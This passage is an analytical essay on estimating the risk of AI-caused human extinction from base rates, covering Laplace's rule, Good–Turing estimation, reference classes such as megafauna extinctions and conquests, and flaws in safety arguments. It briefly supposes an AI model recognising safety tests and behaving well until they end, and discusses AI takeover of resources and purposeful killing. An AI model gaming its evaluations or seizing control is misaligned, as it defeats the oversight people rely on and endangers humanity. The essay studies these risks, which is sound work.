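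*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a real medical case of the same form. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. About 1 baby in 250,000 has the disorder. The test had never given a false positive, and if its false-positive rate were zero, Casey would certainly have had the disorder. After consulting medical experts, Winkler, Smith and Fryback put the rate at 1 in 14,000 instead. The positive result therefore raised the odds almost 14,000-fold, but the probability that Casey had the disorder was still only 5.3 percent.

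The calculation for the screening test uses a known detection rate, 99.9 percent of babies who have the disorder. For AI, the corresponding figure is the share of extinction-causing technologies that would be as novel as AI. Nobody knows that share, so the 1 percent and the 9 percent are upper limits, reached only if every such technology would be that novel. There is a decent reason to think many would be, since people have lived with familiar technologies long enough to know that they don't kill everyone. But someone might end humanity with a virus made by fairly ordinary laboratory methods. If only half of extinction-causing technologies would be as novel as AI, the 9 percent falls to about 5. If they are no more likely than harmless ones to be that novel, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 1 in 1,000.

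Describing AI more narrowly does not help. Adding details, for instance that AI is the only technology whose makers trained it on most of the public internet, can push the bottom share towards zero and raise the ceiling as high as one likes. But hardly any extinction-causing technology would fit that description either, so the top share falls too and the actual ratio may not change, just as the rarity of a car's green paint is not evidence about its gearbox.

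### A clean record

The figure of 1 in 102 comes from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century, when he asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow. Treat every technology as a trial with the same unknown chance of disaster. Laplace assumed that, before any trials, this chance is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. After n trials without a disaster, the probability of a disaster in the next one is then:

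1 ÷ (n + 2)

The rule amounts to adding two imaginary cases to the record, one with a disaster and one without. Winkler and colleagues use a more general version, in which the prior counts as *a* disasters in *a + b* imaginary cases. After n real cases without a disaster, the estimate is a ÷ (a + b + n). The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that adds half an imaginary case with a disaster and half a case without one, which gives 0.5 ÷ (n + 1), or 1 ÷ (2n + 2).

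Statisticians call both of these priors noninformative because they are meant to reflect no opinion. The table compares them with two priors that do reflect one.

| Prior | Before any cases | After 10 cases, no disaster | After 100 cases, no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 50% | 8.3% | 0.98% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 4.5% | 0.50% |
| Half on "it can never happen", half on Laplace | 25% | 0.69% | 0.01% |
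| One imaginary disaster in 1,000 cases | 0.1% | 0.099% | 0.091% |

After 100 cases, the highest estimate is about a hundred times the lowest, though all four use the same facts. One row puts a lump of probability on "never". Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2024), in *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference*, trace this idea to Jeffreys, who saw more than a century ago that an unbroken record may call for such a lump. The noninformative priors are less neutral than their name suggests. According to Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, they distort an estimate most when few events have been observed, and here there have been none.

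Laplace's rule gives the first technology anyone ever invented a 50 percent chance of ending humanity. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson objects to the same feature when forecasters use the rule to predict the arrival of AGI, and calls the 50 percent "implausibly high". Davidson instead chooses the probability for the first trial by considering comparable cases, then updates it in the usual way. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of getting through 100 technologies without a disaster is 1 in 101, so anyone who adopts the rule has to believe that humanity has been very lucky. If we instead start as though we had already seen one disaster in 1,000 cases, the chance is about 91 percent.

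These rules also show how discarding the record changes an estimate. A person who uses Laplace's rule and then decides that 100 old technologies have no bearing on AI goes from 0.98 percent back to 50. Treating novelty as evidence gives practically the same result. With Laplace's 1 in 102 as the prior, multiplying the odds by the maximum of 102 gives odds of 102 to 101. The 50 percent is the rule's starting value, and novelty only removes the evidence that had lowered it. A person who began at 1 in 1,000 and discards the same 100 technologies goes from 0.091 percent to 0.1 percent. Two people can therefore agree that AI makes the record irrelevant and still differ 500-fold, because each is left with what they believed before looking at it.

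Laplace's rule also gives different answers depending on how time is divided into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists, Ada and Byron, in a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. Ada treats the decade as one quiet trial and finds a 2 in 3 chance that the next decade will be quiet too. Byron treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 11 in 21, or 52 percent. They disagree because the rule starts each trial at even odds, so dividing the same period into more trials raises the number of earthquakes expected in it. Before looking at any data, Ada gave a quiet decade a 1 in 2 chance and Byron gave it a 1 in 11 chance.

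Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that does not depend on the size of the pieces. If nothing has happened in T years, the chance that nothing will happen in the next t years is:

1 ÷ (1 + t/T)

This removes the disagreement between Ada and Byron, but the result still depends on when we start counting. If we start from industrial technology, roughly 250 years ago, the formula gives about a 9 percent chance that some technology will end humanity in the next 25 years. If we start from farming, perhaps 10,000 years ago, it gives 0.25 percent. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula is a poor guide when there is good reason to think an event is rare and the record is short. Their warning also applies to published estimates of extinction risk that use rules of this kind.

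Counting technologies raises the same difficulty. A list of every major invention since farming may have 100 cases, but grouping them into families (all engines together, all medicines together) may leave only 10. Laplace's rule gives about 1 percent for the first list and about 8 percent for the second. If only ten or so past technologies were new enough to be worth comparing with AI, the estimate would rise about eightfold. That would be a reasonable argument for using a smaller reference class, but someone would have to name its members.

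### Wider uncertainty

Novelty may also make forecasters less certain without making them more pessimistic. For example, a forecast of a technology's effect, on a scale from enormous benefit to enormous harm, might follow a bell curve (a normal distribution). The standard deviation measures the curve's spread, and about 95 percent of the probability lies within two standard deviations of the average. If extinction is four standard deviations from the average on the harmful side, the chance of an outcome at least that bad is about 0.003 percent.

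Now suppose that AI is new enough to double the spread without changing the average. Extinction is then only two standard deviations from the average, so its probability is about 2.3 percent. The added uncertainty alone raises the probability more than 700-fold, which is the best case for saying that novelty matters. Someone who finds AI baffling should give extreme outcomes more probability than someone who is confident that it will turn out like electricity.

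The calculation also raises the probability of an equally extreme good outcome, one as far above the average as extinction is below it, from 0.003 to 2.3 percent. Cowen's remark that destroying is easier than creating would be a reason to widen the bad side of the distribution more than the good side, but it is a claim about the world that needs its own defence.

Widening the spread can also raise the chance of extinction only so far. At three times the original spread the chance is about 9 percent, and at ten times it is about 34 percent. As long as the average stays on the safe side of the threshold, the chance never passes 50 percent, so uncertainty alone cannot make extinction probable.

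The 700-fold increase depends on the bell curve, whose tails thin out very quickly. Many kinds of harm have fatter tails. Under one simple fat-tailed distribution, a disaster ten times worse is one-tenth as likely, and doubling the spread only doubles the chance of passing any high threshold. Someone who already expected fat tails would therefore start from a higher risk estimate and raise it less because of novelty.

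Uncertainty about a probability is easy to confuse with uncertainty about the size of an effect. Being unsure of a probability does not in itself raise it. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of extinction is either 0 or 2 percent and finds both equally likely. The forecaster's overall probability is 1 percent, as it would be if the two candidates were 0.9 and 1.1 percent. The uncertainty does change how the forecaster should respond to new evidence.

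Statisticians handle this with partial pooling, estimating a new case partly from its reference class and partly from its own results. The less the new case resembles the class, the less weight the class gets. Winkler and colleagues give an example, though they do not use the term. An old contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on scans, causes a serious reaction in 0.15 percent of patients. A new agent should be similar, but this is uncertain. They suppose a 95 percent chance that its risk is less than five times the old one's. That much doubt is equivalent to having observed only 28 patients on the new agent. After a report of 167 patients with no serious reactions, the estimated risk falls from 0.15 percent to 0.022 percent.

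The weight of 28 patients reflects how novel the new agent is. In the table below, only the 28-patient row uses Winkler and colleagues' prior. The other rows apply the same formula to agents much more or much less similar to the old one.

| Weight given to the old agent's record | Risk for the first patient | After 167 patients without a reaction | If the very first patient reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
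| 1,000 patients | 0.15% | 0.13% | 0.25% |
| 28 patients | 0.15% | 0.022% | 3.6% |
| 1 patient | 0.15% | 0.0009% | 50% |

Novelty has no effect on the risk for the first patient, which is 0.15 percent in every row, but it greatly affects how much later evidence should change the estimate. One bad reaction to a familiar kind of drug looks like bad luck. The same reaction to an unfamiliar kind should raise the estimate much more, and 167 patients without a reaction should lower it much more. If AI is as new as people say, a single serious incident ought to raise their estimates a lot and years of uneventful use ought to lower them a lot, though people rarely accept both conclusions.

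Partial pooling assumes that the new agent's risk is, on average, the same as the old one's. A chemist who noticed that the new molecule binds to heart tissue would have reason to drop that assumption and start with a higher estimate of the risk. The reason would be the binding rather than the novelty, since an entirely new molecule might not bind to heart tissue.

### Outcomes nobody has seen before

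Perhaps the right reference class is past technologies, which have often had effects that no earlier technology was known to have had, such as thinning the ozone layer. If that happens regularly, one can estimate how often, and the estimate is a base rate for unprecedented outcomes in general.

The mathematics comes from wartime codebreaking. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, credits the central formula to Alan Turing, whom he had assisted at Bletchley Park. Good explained it with animals. A naturalist catches N of them and counts n₁, the number of species that appear exactly once. The chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is approximately:

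n₁ ÷ N

This works because any animal in the sample could have been the last one caught. An animal caught last would have been a new species only if no other animal in the sample belonged to its species. That is true of n₁ of the N animals, so the chance that the next animal is a new species is about n₁/N. The method is still in use, and *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) gives the same fraction as the standard estimate of what a sample has missed.

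Suppose a historian sorts 100 technologies by the most striking kind of outcome each produced, and six kinds appear exactly once. The chance that the next technology produces a new kind of outcome is then about 6 percent, which is high enough to take seriously even though the record contains no example of that outcome.

But the 6 percent covers every outcome that is not on the list, including pleasant ones. If extinction made up a tenth of that 6 percent, the risk would be 0.6 percent, and if it made up a thousandth, the risk would be 0.006 percent. The sample gives no information about that share because it contains none of the missing kinds of outcome. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, illustrates this gap between the total and its parts with a New Zealand study of cancer among Māori women under 30. The study tracked 75 types of cancer, and the 58 new cases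 that year covered only 37 of them. Estimating the chance that the next case would be one of the other 38 types is a familiar problem, but Painsky found that statisticians had mostly ignored how to estimate the chance of each particular type.

Past cases can at least set an upper limit on the chance of something that has never happened. If a single outcome has not occurred in n cases, the statistical rule of three puts its chance at no more than 3 ÷ n, with 95 percent confidence. After 100 technologies without an extinction, the limit is 3 percent, because a 3 percent chance each time would produce 100 technologies without an extinction only about one time in twenty. Painsky derived a limit that covers all the unseen outcomes at once, even when nobody knows how many there are. For 100 cases, it limits the chance of the most likely one to a little under 6 percent. These limits are loose, and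 they are the same for extinction as for any other outcome that has not happened, such as a technology making everyone immortal.

An older approach has the same gap. In 1838 the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed adding a category for "something new" to Laplace's rule. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Zabell 1992) models the proposal with an urn that starts with one black ball and one ball of a different colour for each known kind of outcome. A player draws a ball at random and puts it back along with another ball, which is the same colour if the drawn ball was coloured and a new colour if it was black. After N draws, the chance that the next one produces something new is 1 ÷ (N + t + 1), where t is the number of kinds known at the start. For 100 technologies and ten known kinds, that is 1 in 111, or 0.9 percent.

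The same 100 technologies give 0.9 percent or 6 percent, depending on the method. De Morgan's rule does not use the number of kinds that turned up only once, and it assumes that the black ball is as likely to be drawn as any other single ball. Zabell allows the black ball a different weight, and making it seven times as heavy would raise the answer to 6 percent. Whatever the ball's weight, the urn contains no information about which new colour the player will add. Zabell explains that people cannot have had prior beliefs about the probability of a species they did not know existed, only about how many common and rare species there are likely to be.

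Extinction is also a poor fit for the black ball. Zabell's theory deals with things nobody had suspected, like a naturalist stumbling on a giant panda, and people have long suspected extinction by machine. In 1920 Karel Čapek wrote a play in which robots kill every human but one. An outcome that people have named but not yet seen belongs among the coloured balls, if it belongs in the urn at all. If the urn starts with one extinction ball, the chance of extinction after 100 draws is 1 in 111, the same as for all the unsuspected outcomes together. Without that ball, the chance is some unknown part of the black ball's 1 in 111. The estimate therefore depends mostly on whether the ball is included, and the 100 technologies give no basis for deciding that.

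The estimate of the total has limits too. Good warned that the formula is more applicable the larger n₁ is, and six is not large. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no method can reliably estimate the chance of something unseen, to within a given proportion of its true size, for every possible distribution. Their proof uses pairs of distributions that can produce identical samples even though something unseen is 40 percent more likely under one than under the other. The Good–Turing formula does work for heavy-tailed distributions, roughly those with a great many rare kinds, but using it here requires assuming that the outcomes of technologies follow one. Mossel and Ohannessian proved a parallel result for the chance of exceeding every value seen so far, so data alone cannot settle whether harm has thin or fat tails.

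All of these estimates also assume that the next technology comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Someone who says AI has nothing in common with past technologies therefore cannot use how often those technologies surprised people as evidence about AI.

### When the argument for safety is wrong

The last calculation concerns people who put the risk extremely low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what to make of a report that gives the chance of a catastrophe as one in a billion. Their own interest was in particle colliders, but the reasoning is general. The report's authors have calculated the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that their argument is sound. The reader wants to know the probability without that assumption. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

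P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The right-hand term is then one in a million, so much larger than the one-in-a-billion term that the reader should put the risk at about a thousand times what the report states. Since neither term can be negative, P(X) can never be less than the right-hand term, however small the report's estimate is.

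A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is optimistic for such reports. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and a paper can have a serious error without being retracted. Among papers sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of statistical results contained mistakes, mostly from rounding and copying. The underlying theory can also be wrong. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its actual age. His theory left out the heat from radioactive decay, which physicists had not yet discovered.

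Novelty raises the floor on the probability of extinction because arguments about unfamiliar systems are more likely to contain a mistake like Kelvin's. Suppose a company publishes an argument that its new AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and an outsider thinks such arguments fail one time in twenty. To find the floor, the outsider multiplies that failure rate by the probability of extinction if the argument fails. The natural figure for that probability is the outsider's prior, because a failed argument usually gives them no reason to change it. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the floor is 1 in 20,000, or 50 times the company's figure. With a prior of 1 in 10, the floor is 1 in 200. Even if the outsider were certain that the argument failed, their estimate would only return to the prior.

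One exception, which matters more for AI than for asteroids, is that the reason an argument fails can itself be evidence of danger. If a company's tests miss a danger because the model recognised the tests and behaved well until they were over, the outsider should think the model much more dangerous than before, whereas a miss caused by a mislabelled spreadsheet should leave the outsider's original estimate unchanged. Cases of the first kind would push the floor above the prior, but only to the extent that models can and do behave that way.

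Ord and colleagues reply to the objection that their method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They say there is no plausible mechanism by which it could, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to be fatal. They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that it is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the reader should still put the risk at about one in ten million. Several independent arguments can justify a lower estimate of the risk than one argument can, because all of them would have to fail together. Two safety arguments that each fail one time in twenty would both fail only one time in 400 if they share no assumptions, but two arguments by the same company about the same model probably do share some.

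The correction also lowers estimates close to 100 percent, much as allowing for surprises turned 99 percent into 90 in the default-failure example. It usually has little effect on estimates in between. Ord and colleagues suggest that it might turn 10 percent into 10.001, because a flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 adds little to an already large figure. Their floor is therefore a strong argument against putting the risk from AI at one in a billion, but it helps very little in choosing between 1 percent and 30.

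## Is human extinction an unprecedented outcome?

Human extinction has never happened. But if AI killed everyone, that could also be described as a species dying out after a more capable one arrived, which has happened often, or as one group losing its power to another, which has happened throughout history. Each description puts the event in a different reference class, with its own base rate, just as a used car can be grouped with all used cars or only with former taxis.

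### Six reference classes for one event

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, which won a second prize in a 2023 Open Philanthropy essay contest, Freitas-Groff tried to collect these base rates and knew of no earlier attempt. He takes the arrival of superhuman AI as given and asks what kinds of past event it would resemble. For each kind, he estimates how often extinction followed, what share of the available resources the newcomer took, or both.

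He makes these estimates for the first ten years, the first fifty years and the newcomer's whole existence. Most classes contain several estimates, which he combines in weighted averages. He gives the most weight to species that met a more capable species, less to other threats that people have said could end humanity, and far less to the rest. The weights are his own judgement, and he invites readers to change them. His averages for the first fifty years are:

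| Reference class | Chance of extinction | Share of resources taken |
|---|---|---|
| Species that met a newly capable species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Other extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | no estimate |
| Past inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% (chance of transforming the world) |
| Products with serious defects | 2.3% | no estimate |
| AI systems up to 2023 | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Governments and companies | no estimate | 20% |

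Freitas-Groff concludes that the prior for extinction by AI before 2070 is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with an average of 0.03 to 4 percent. The prior for AI control of the resources people now have is much higher, between 5 and 60 percent, with an average of 16 to 26 percent.

The 0.03 percent and the 4 percent are two averages of the same figures. The 4 percent is the arithmetic mean. The 0.03 percent is a geometric mean, which multiplies odds instead of adding probabilities, so very small estimates pull it down far. For estimates of 10 percent and 0.001 percent, the arithmetic mean is 5 percent and the geometric mean is about 0.1 percent. Forecasters often use the geometric mean to pool several people's answers to one question. But someone who thinks one of these classes is right, and doesn't know which, should use the arithmetic mean, because it weights each class by its chance of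 being right. The 4 percent is therefore the better summary, although it depends heavily on the weights.

Freitas-Groff calls the survey rough, and parts of it are. The 30.5 percent for AI systems can't be right, because it is supposed to be an average of estimates and the smallest of them is 34.3 percent. To get the 0.07 percent, he extrapolated from at most a few dozen fatal incidents to the death of 8 billion people, using curves that all failed a statistical test of fit. The figures for products range from 58.5 percent, the share of car models that manufacturers recalled within fifty years, to 2 in 10 billion, the chance of dying from contaminated meat. He gives these classes little weight. The species and the inventions deserve a closer look.

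### Species that met a more capable one

The highest figures in the survey come from the megafauna, large animals such as mammoths and giant ground sloths. About half of all megafauna species died out between roughly 40,000 and 4,000 years ago, shortly after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff uses this figure in three ways:

- Undivided, it gives a 50 percent chance of extinction.
- Divided by the 8 living species of great ape, it gives 6.25 percent.
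- Divided by about 450 living species of primate, it gives 0.11 percent.

The divisions give averages. Humans are one of the eight great ape species, and the other seven have not driven any species extinct, as far as he knows. The average toll per great ape species is therefore (50 + 7 × 0) ÷ 8, or 6.25 percent. The calculation for primates works the same way.

He includes the other apes because most arguments about the danger of AI concern intelligence in general, and so should apply to other intelligent animals. Great apes have large frontal lobes, use tools and resemble humans in many other ways. Counting all 450 primate species is a looser standard. Some of them are not very clever, but he expects there are enough clever animals outside the group, such as marine mammals, to replace them in the count.

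Dividing by eight assumes that a newcomer has a 1 in 8 chance of resembling humans in whatever made them so destructive, and that half of the species it meets will die out if it does. Put that way, 1 in 450 is hard to defend for AI. A superhuman AI would by definition outdo people at the things people do better than gorillas, such as planning and inventing tools, so it shouldn't be treated as a random primate. Even 1 in 8 looks low. Someone who puts the chance at 60 percent would get a 30 percent chance of extinction. Freitas-Groff concedes that the exceptional species is probably also the most intelligent.

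But the undivided 50 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from many victims and only one newcomer. Greater intelligence has not usually been enough to give one species control over another's fate. Freitas-Groff quotes Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them.

The 50 percent figure also depends on humans being as vulnerable as a typical large animal. In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt breaks down the mammals lost in the same period by size and region. Of the species weighing over a tonne, 79 percent disappeared, compared with 36 percent of those weighing 50 to 150 kilograms, a range that includes most adult humans. Australia and its neighbouring islands lost 38 of 56 species, while the region that includes southern Africa lost 7 of 136. African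 animals had evolved alongside humans and their ancestors, whereas Australian animals encountered skilled hunters suddenly. Freitas-Groff likens the Australian case to a sudden jump in what AI can do. If the comparison holds, people who live through a gradual improvement in AI would be in the position of the African animals.

Humans did not cause all of these losses. Steinhardt follows a review that attributes the extinctions in Eurasia mainly to climate change and those in Australia and on islands mainly to humans.

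Island birds are the most useful cases for judging the effect of novelty. According to a study Freitas-Groff uses, each predatory mammal that people brought to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while plant-eating mammals did not raise it. Both kinds of mammal were equally new to the islands, so the difference came from their diet.

Even predators rarely wipe out their prey. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the published version of Steinhardt's draft, gives two conditions that usually have to hold for this to happen. The prey must lack defences against a new predator, and the predator must have other food, because otherwise its own numbers collapse before the last of the prey is dead. Humans met both conditions, the second because they ate almost anything. An AI that depended on people to make its chips and run its power stations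 would not meet the second condition until it had replaced them.

Humans are also unusually hard to wipe out, because there are billions of them on every continent and they can live on many kinds of food. Steinhardt cites a finding that more intelligent mammals were less likely to die out during the megafauna extinctions. He found no study of whether more intelligent species cause more extinctions, which is the question that matters most here.

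Turning thousands of years of hunting into a fifty-year forecast requires a further assumption about how fast AI acts. Freitas-Groff estimates that if AI acted at the speed of a biological species, it would cause practically no extinctions in its first fifty years. If its speed depended on how much computation it performed, it could do the equivalent of all human thinking up to the extinction of the megafauna within fifty years. His 6.7 percent figure combines both assumptions, so it depends partly on a forecast of how much computation AI will perform.

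### Transforming the world and ending it

Based on the class of past inventions, Freitas-Groff finds that over fifty years a major invention has a 13.7 percent chance of transforming the world and a threatening one has a 3.9 percent chance of causing human extinction. He defines transformation as a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or the invention of writing.

The first rate comes mostly from the historical record, because some inventions have transformed the world, but it depends on which inventions he counts. He gets 17.8 percent for inventions that might have looked transformative beforehand and about 1.3 percent for historic inventions of every kind.

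No invention has caused extinction, so the second rate comes mostly from the prior. Freitas-Groff went through a list of historic inventions and picked those he could imagine leading to something like extinction. He then applied Jeffreys' prior, under which the estimate starts at 50 percent and falls with each harmless case. He got 5 percent when he counted nine broad categories of invention and 0.6 percent when he counted 81 separate inventions. A third method, based on how many of today's emerging technologies people plausibly call a threat, gave about seven cases and 6.3 percent.

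He thinks the 3.9 percent should perhaps be treated as an upper bound, because the calculation leaves out everything else we know, including that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. That seems right. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the same 81 inventions would give a rate below 0.1 percent.

An invention that changes very little cannot kill everyone, so learning that AI will transform the world should raise the chance of extinction. As with novelty, the increase has a limit. Based on the two rates, the limit is a factor of 100 ÷ 13.7, or about seven, though this is approximate because he drew the rates from different selections of inventions. A starting estimate of 3.9 percent could therefore rise to at most about 29 percent, and one of 0.1 percent to about 0.7 percent. The record of inventions supports the factor of seven much better than it supports either starting estimate.

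### Losing power without dying out

Loss of power has far more precedents than extinction. Within twenty years of the Norman Conquest of England in 1066, a few thousand newcomers held most of the land, and the English went on living there with much less control over it. Such conquests are common enough that few people would call a new one unprecedented.

Freitas-Groff uses governments and companies instead, reasoning that a large organisation is in some sense more intelligent than any of its members. Government spending in the United States equals about 44 percent of the economy, and companies hold more than half of the world's assets. He estimates that organisations eventually control 40 percent of resources, and he halves that figure for the first fifty years because AI might take over no faster than organisations did.

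As he points out, the comparison is clearly flawed because organisations consist of people, who often hand over their resources willingly and can sometimes get them back. He also considered counting the disappearance of indigenous peoples, and noted a projection that 90 percent of minority languages will die out. He left these cases out because much of this loss is assimilation rather than extinction. Yet assimilation is close to what people fear when they worry about losing power.

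Freitas-Groff's estimate of 16 to 26 percent for AI control of resources includes futures that are not disasters, such as ones in which AI runs much of the economy on people's instructions and everyone is better off. The estimate is partly based on forecasts of how many work tasks machines could automate, and a firm can automate tasks such as payroll without losing power to the software. He places the risk of existential catastrophe between his figures for extinction and for control. He guesses that a future in which AI confines humans to Earth by force or manipulation could be ten times as likely as extinction.

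Past conquests also lack the permanence that would make a loss of power an existential catastrophe. The English nobility never recovered the land it lost to the Normans, but the descendants of both groups became one people. Other conquered nations regained their independence. The base rate of one group losing power to another is high, but no group has ever taken power from all humans at once, let alone permanently. Anyone who cites conquests as precedents for AI takeover therefore still has to explain why this loss would last.

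### Scaling up from past catastrophes

Extinction could also be the extreme end of a scale that includes wars, famines and plagues. Steinhardt found 85 events that killed at least 0.1 percent of the world's population: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. Technological accidents killed far fewer people.

Only 17 events killed 1 percent or more of humanity within a decade, and only two killed over 10 percent: the Black Death (27 percent) and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian (15 percent). The worst since 1500, the Second World War, killed 3.1 percent. Steinhardt therefore extrapolated from smaller events to estimate that catastrophes killing 10 percent of humanity occur at a rate of 0.2 percent a year. He used a pattern in which events ten times as deadly are one-tenth as frequent.

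Extending the pattern once more, to events that kill everyone, gives a rate of 0.02 percent a year, or 1 in 5,000, though Steinhardt does not take this step. At that rate, we would expect about 40 such events in the past 200,000 years, and the chance of humans surviving that long would be practically zero. The pattern must fail somewhere between disasters the size of the Black Death and extinction. One likely reason is that these disasters weaken as they go on. A disease that kills too many of its hosts has trouble spreading, and a famine eases when there are fewer people to feed.

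Extinction therefore needs a cause that continues until everyone is dead. Freitas-Groff makes a similar point when he explains why the risk from asteroids and other known threats may be too low a benchmark for AI. Killing every human by accident is difficult, but a system that pursues goals might do it on purpose. That is a reason to put the risk from AI above the 0.005 percent for known threats, provided that AI systems will have such goals.

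Steinhardt also argues that base rates help to identify what is actually new, in reply to people who say the present is too different from the past for base rates to matter. Many technologies have appeared without causing a catastrophe on his scale, so being a technology cannot by itself raise the risk far above the base rate. He therefore looks for features that AI shares with past causes of catastrophe. Like a germ or an invasive species, AI can copy itself and adapt quickly, and people have had no chance to evolve defences against it. Like an army, AI systems might coordinate, possibly in much larger groups than the 150 or so people that evolution equipped humans to handle.

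On this basis he adds 10 percentage points for AI to a 5 percent base rate for a catastrophe that kills 10 percent of humanity within 25 years. He presents the 10 points as a personal expectation, and they concern an event far short of extinction. They are also hard to check, because a feature that AI shares with something dangerous may not be what makes that thing dangerous. Computer worms have copied themselves around the world since the 1980s without causing mass deaths. Still, his method identifies particular features of AI that other people can debate.

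### What survival so far rules out

The length of time humans have existed limits how likely extinction can be from natural causes. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction is the same small number μ every year, the chance of lasting t years is:

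e^(−μt)

If the annual probability of extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of our species lasting 200,000 years would be less than one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so 1 in 87,000 is a likely upper limit. Using the 2 million years for which the genus *Homo* has existed lowers the likely limit to 1 in 870,000 a year.

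These limits cover all natural hazards combined, including any that nobody has identified, and the fossil record supports them. Among the estimates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare, the highest typical rate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million years for each species, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. A recent estimate puts very large volcanic eruptions at one every 17,000 years, which is almost as often as the loosest limit (1 in 14,000 a year) allows for extinction and about 50 times as often as the strictest (1 in 870,000) allows. The estimate doesn't contradict the limits, because such eruptions need not come close to killing everyone. Steinhardt lists the eruption of Toba, 74,000 years ago, as having possibly killed 97 percent of humans, while Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite archaeological evidence that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

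These limits apply only to hazards that our ancestors also faced, not to new technologies. In the formula, t is the number of years humans have been exposed to a hazard. For nuclear weapons, t is 81, and the standard that gave 1 in 87,000 for natural hazards allows a risk of up to 2.8 percent a year. For superhuman AI, t is zero. The chance of surviving zero years is 100 percent whatever the value of μ, so the record sets no limit on the risk.

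A looser limit on a risk is not evidence that the risk is higher. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, applies the same rule for events that have never happened to natural extinction and to nuclear weapons. He gets about 2 in a million a year for natural extinction and about 4 in 1,000 a year for nuclear weapons. The second figure is some 2,000 times the first only because the record is shorter, 77 years against 200,000. The rule would give the microwave oven about the same chance of ending humanity as the atomic bomb, because the two inventions are about the same age.

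Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do think the risks people create are probably greater than natural ones, but they base this on other evidence. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes. They admit that this estimate is far more speculative than their limits. But unlike the weapon's age, it at least concerns how a particular weapon might kill everyone.

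Baum thinks humanity's survival record is weak evidence even about natural hazards today. For most of the past 200,000 years humans lived in small groups that could survive without one another, whereas most people now depend on worldwide trade and electricity. He also objects to counting only extinction, because a collapse from which civilisation never recovered could be almost as bad, and civilisation is only about 10,000 years old. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues partly answer him on extinction. For natural disease to have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions would need to have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, and possibly by 870. Baum's objection about collapse still holds, and it matters for AI because definitions of existential catastrophe usually include collapse without recovery.

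### Nobody can record their own extinction

Human history cannot contain a record of human extinction. As *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* points out, observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far. This is called an observer selection effect. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that it leads people to systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would kill all observers.

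Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their limits. They assumed that after *Homo sapiens* appeared, some further step, such as developing language or science, was needed before anyone could study the past. In their simplest model, that step has the same small chance of happening every year. However small they made the chance, the limits rose by less than a factor of two.

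The distortion is small because, if the risk of extinction were high, the species that survived long enough to study it would usually have short histories. Suppose species like ours typically died out after 1,000 years, while science took a million years to develop on average. Almost all of them would die out before developing science. The rare exceptions would have developed it extremely early, so their scholars would look back on about 1,000 years of history, compared with at least 200,000 for us.

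The argument fails if science could not have developed early. If it always took almost exactly 200,000 years, anyone studying the past would find a record of at least that length, whatever the risk of extinction had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this implausible. If humans had faced a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction every year, their chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been less than one in 100 million. Anyone who accepts that humans could have been that lucky can hardly rule out the less unlikely possibility that science developed early. The timing of cultural change has also varied a great deal. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

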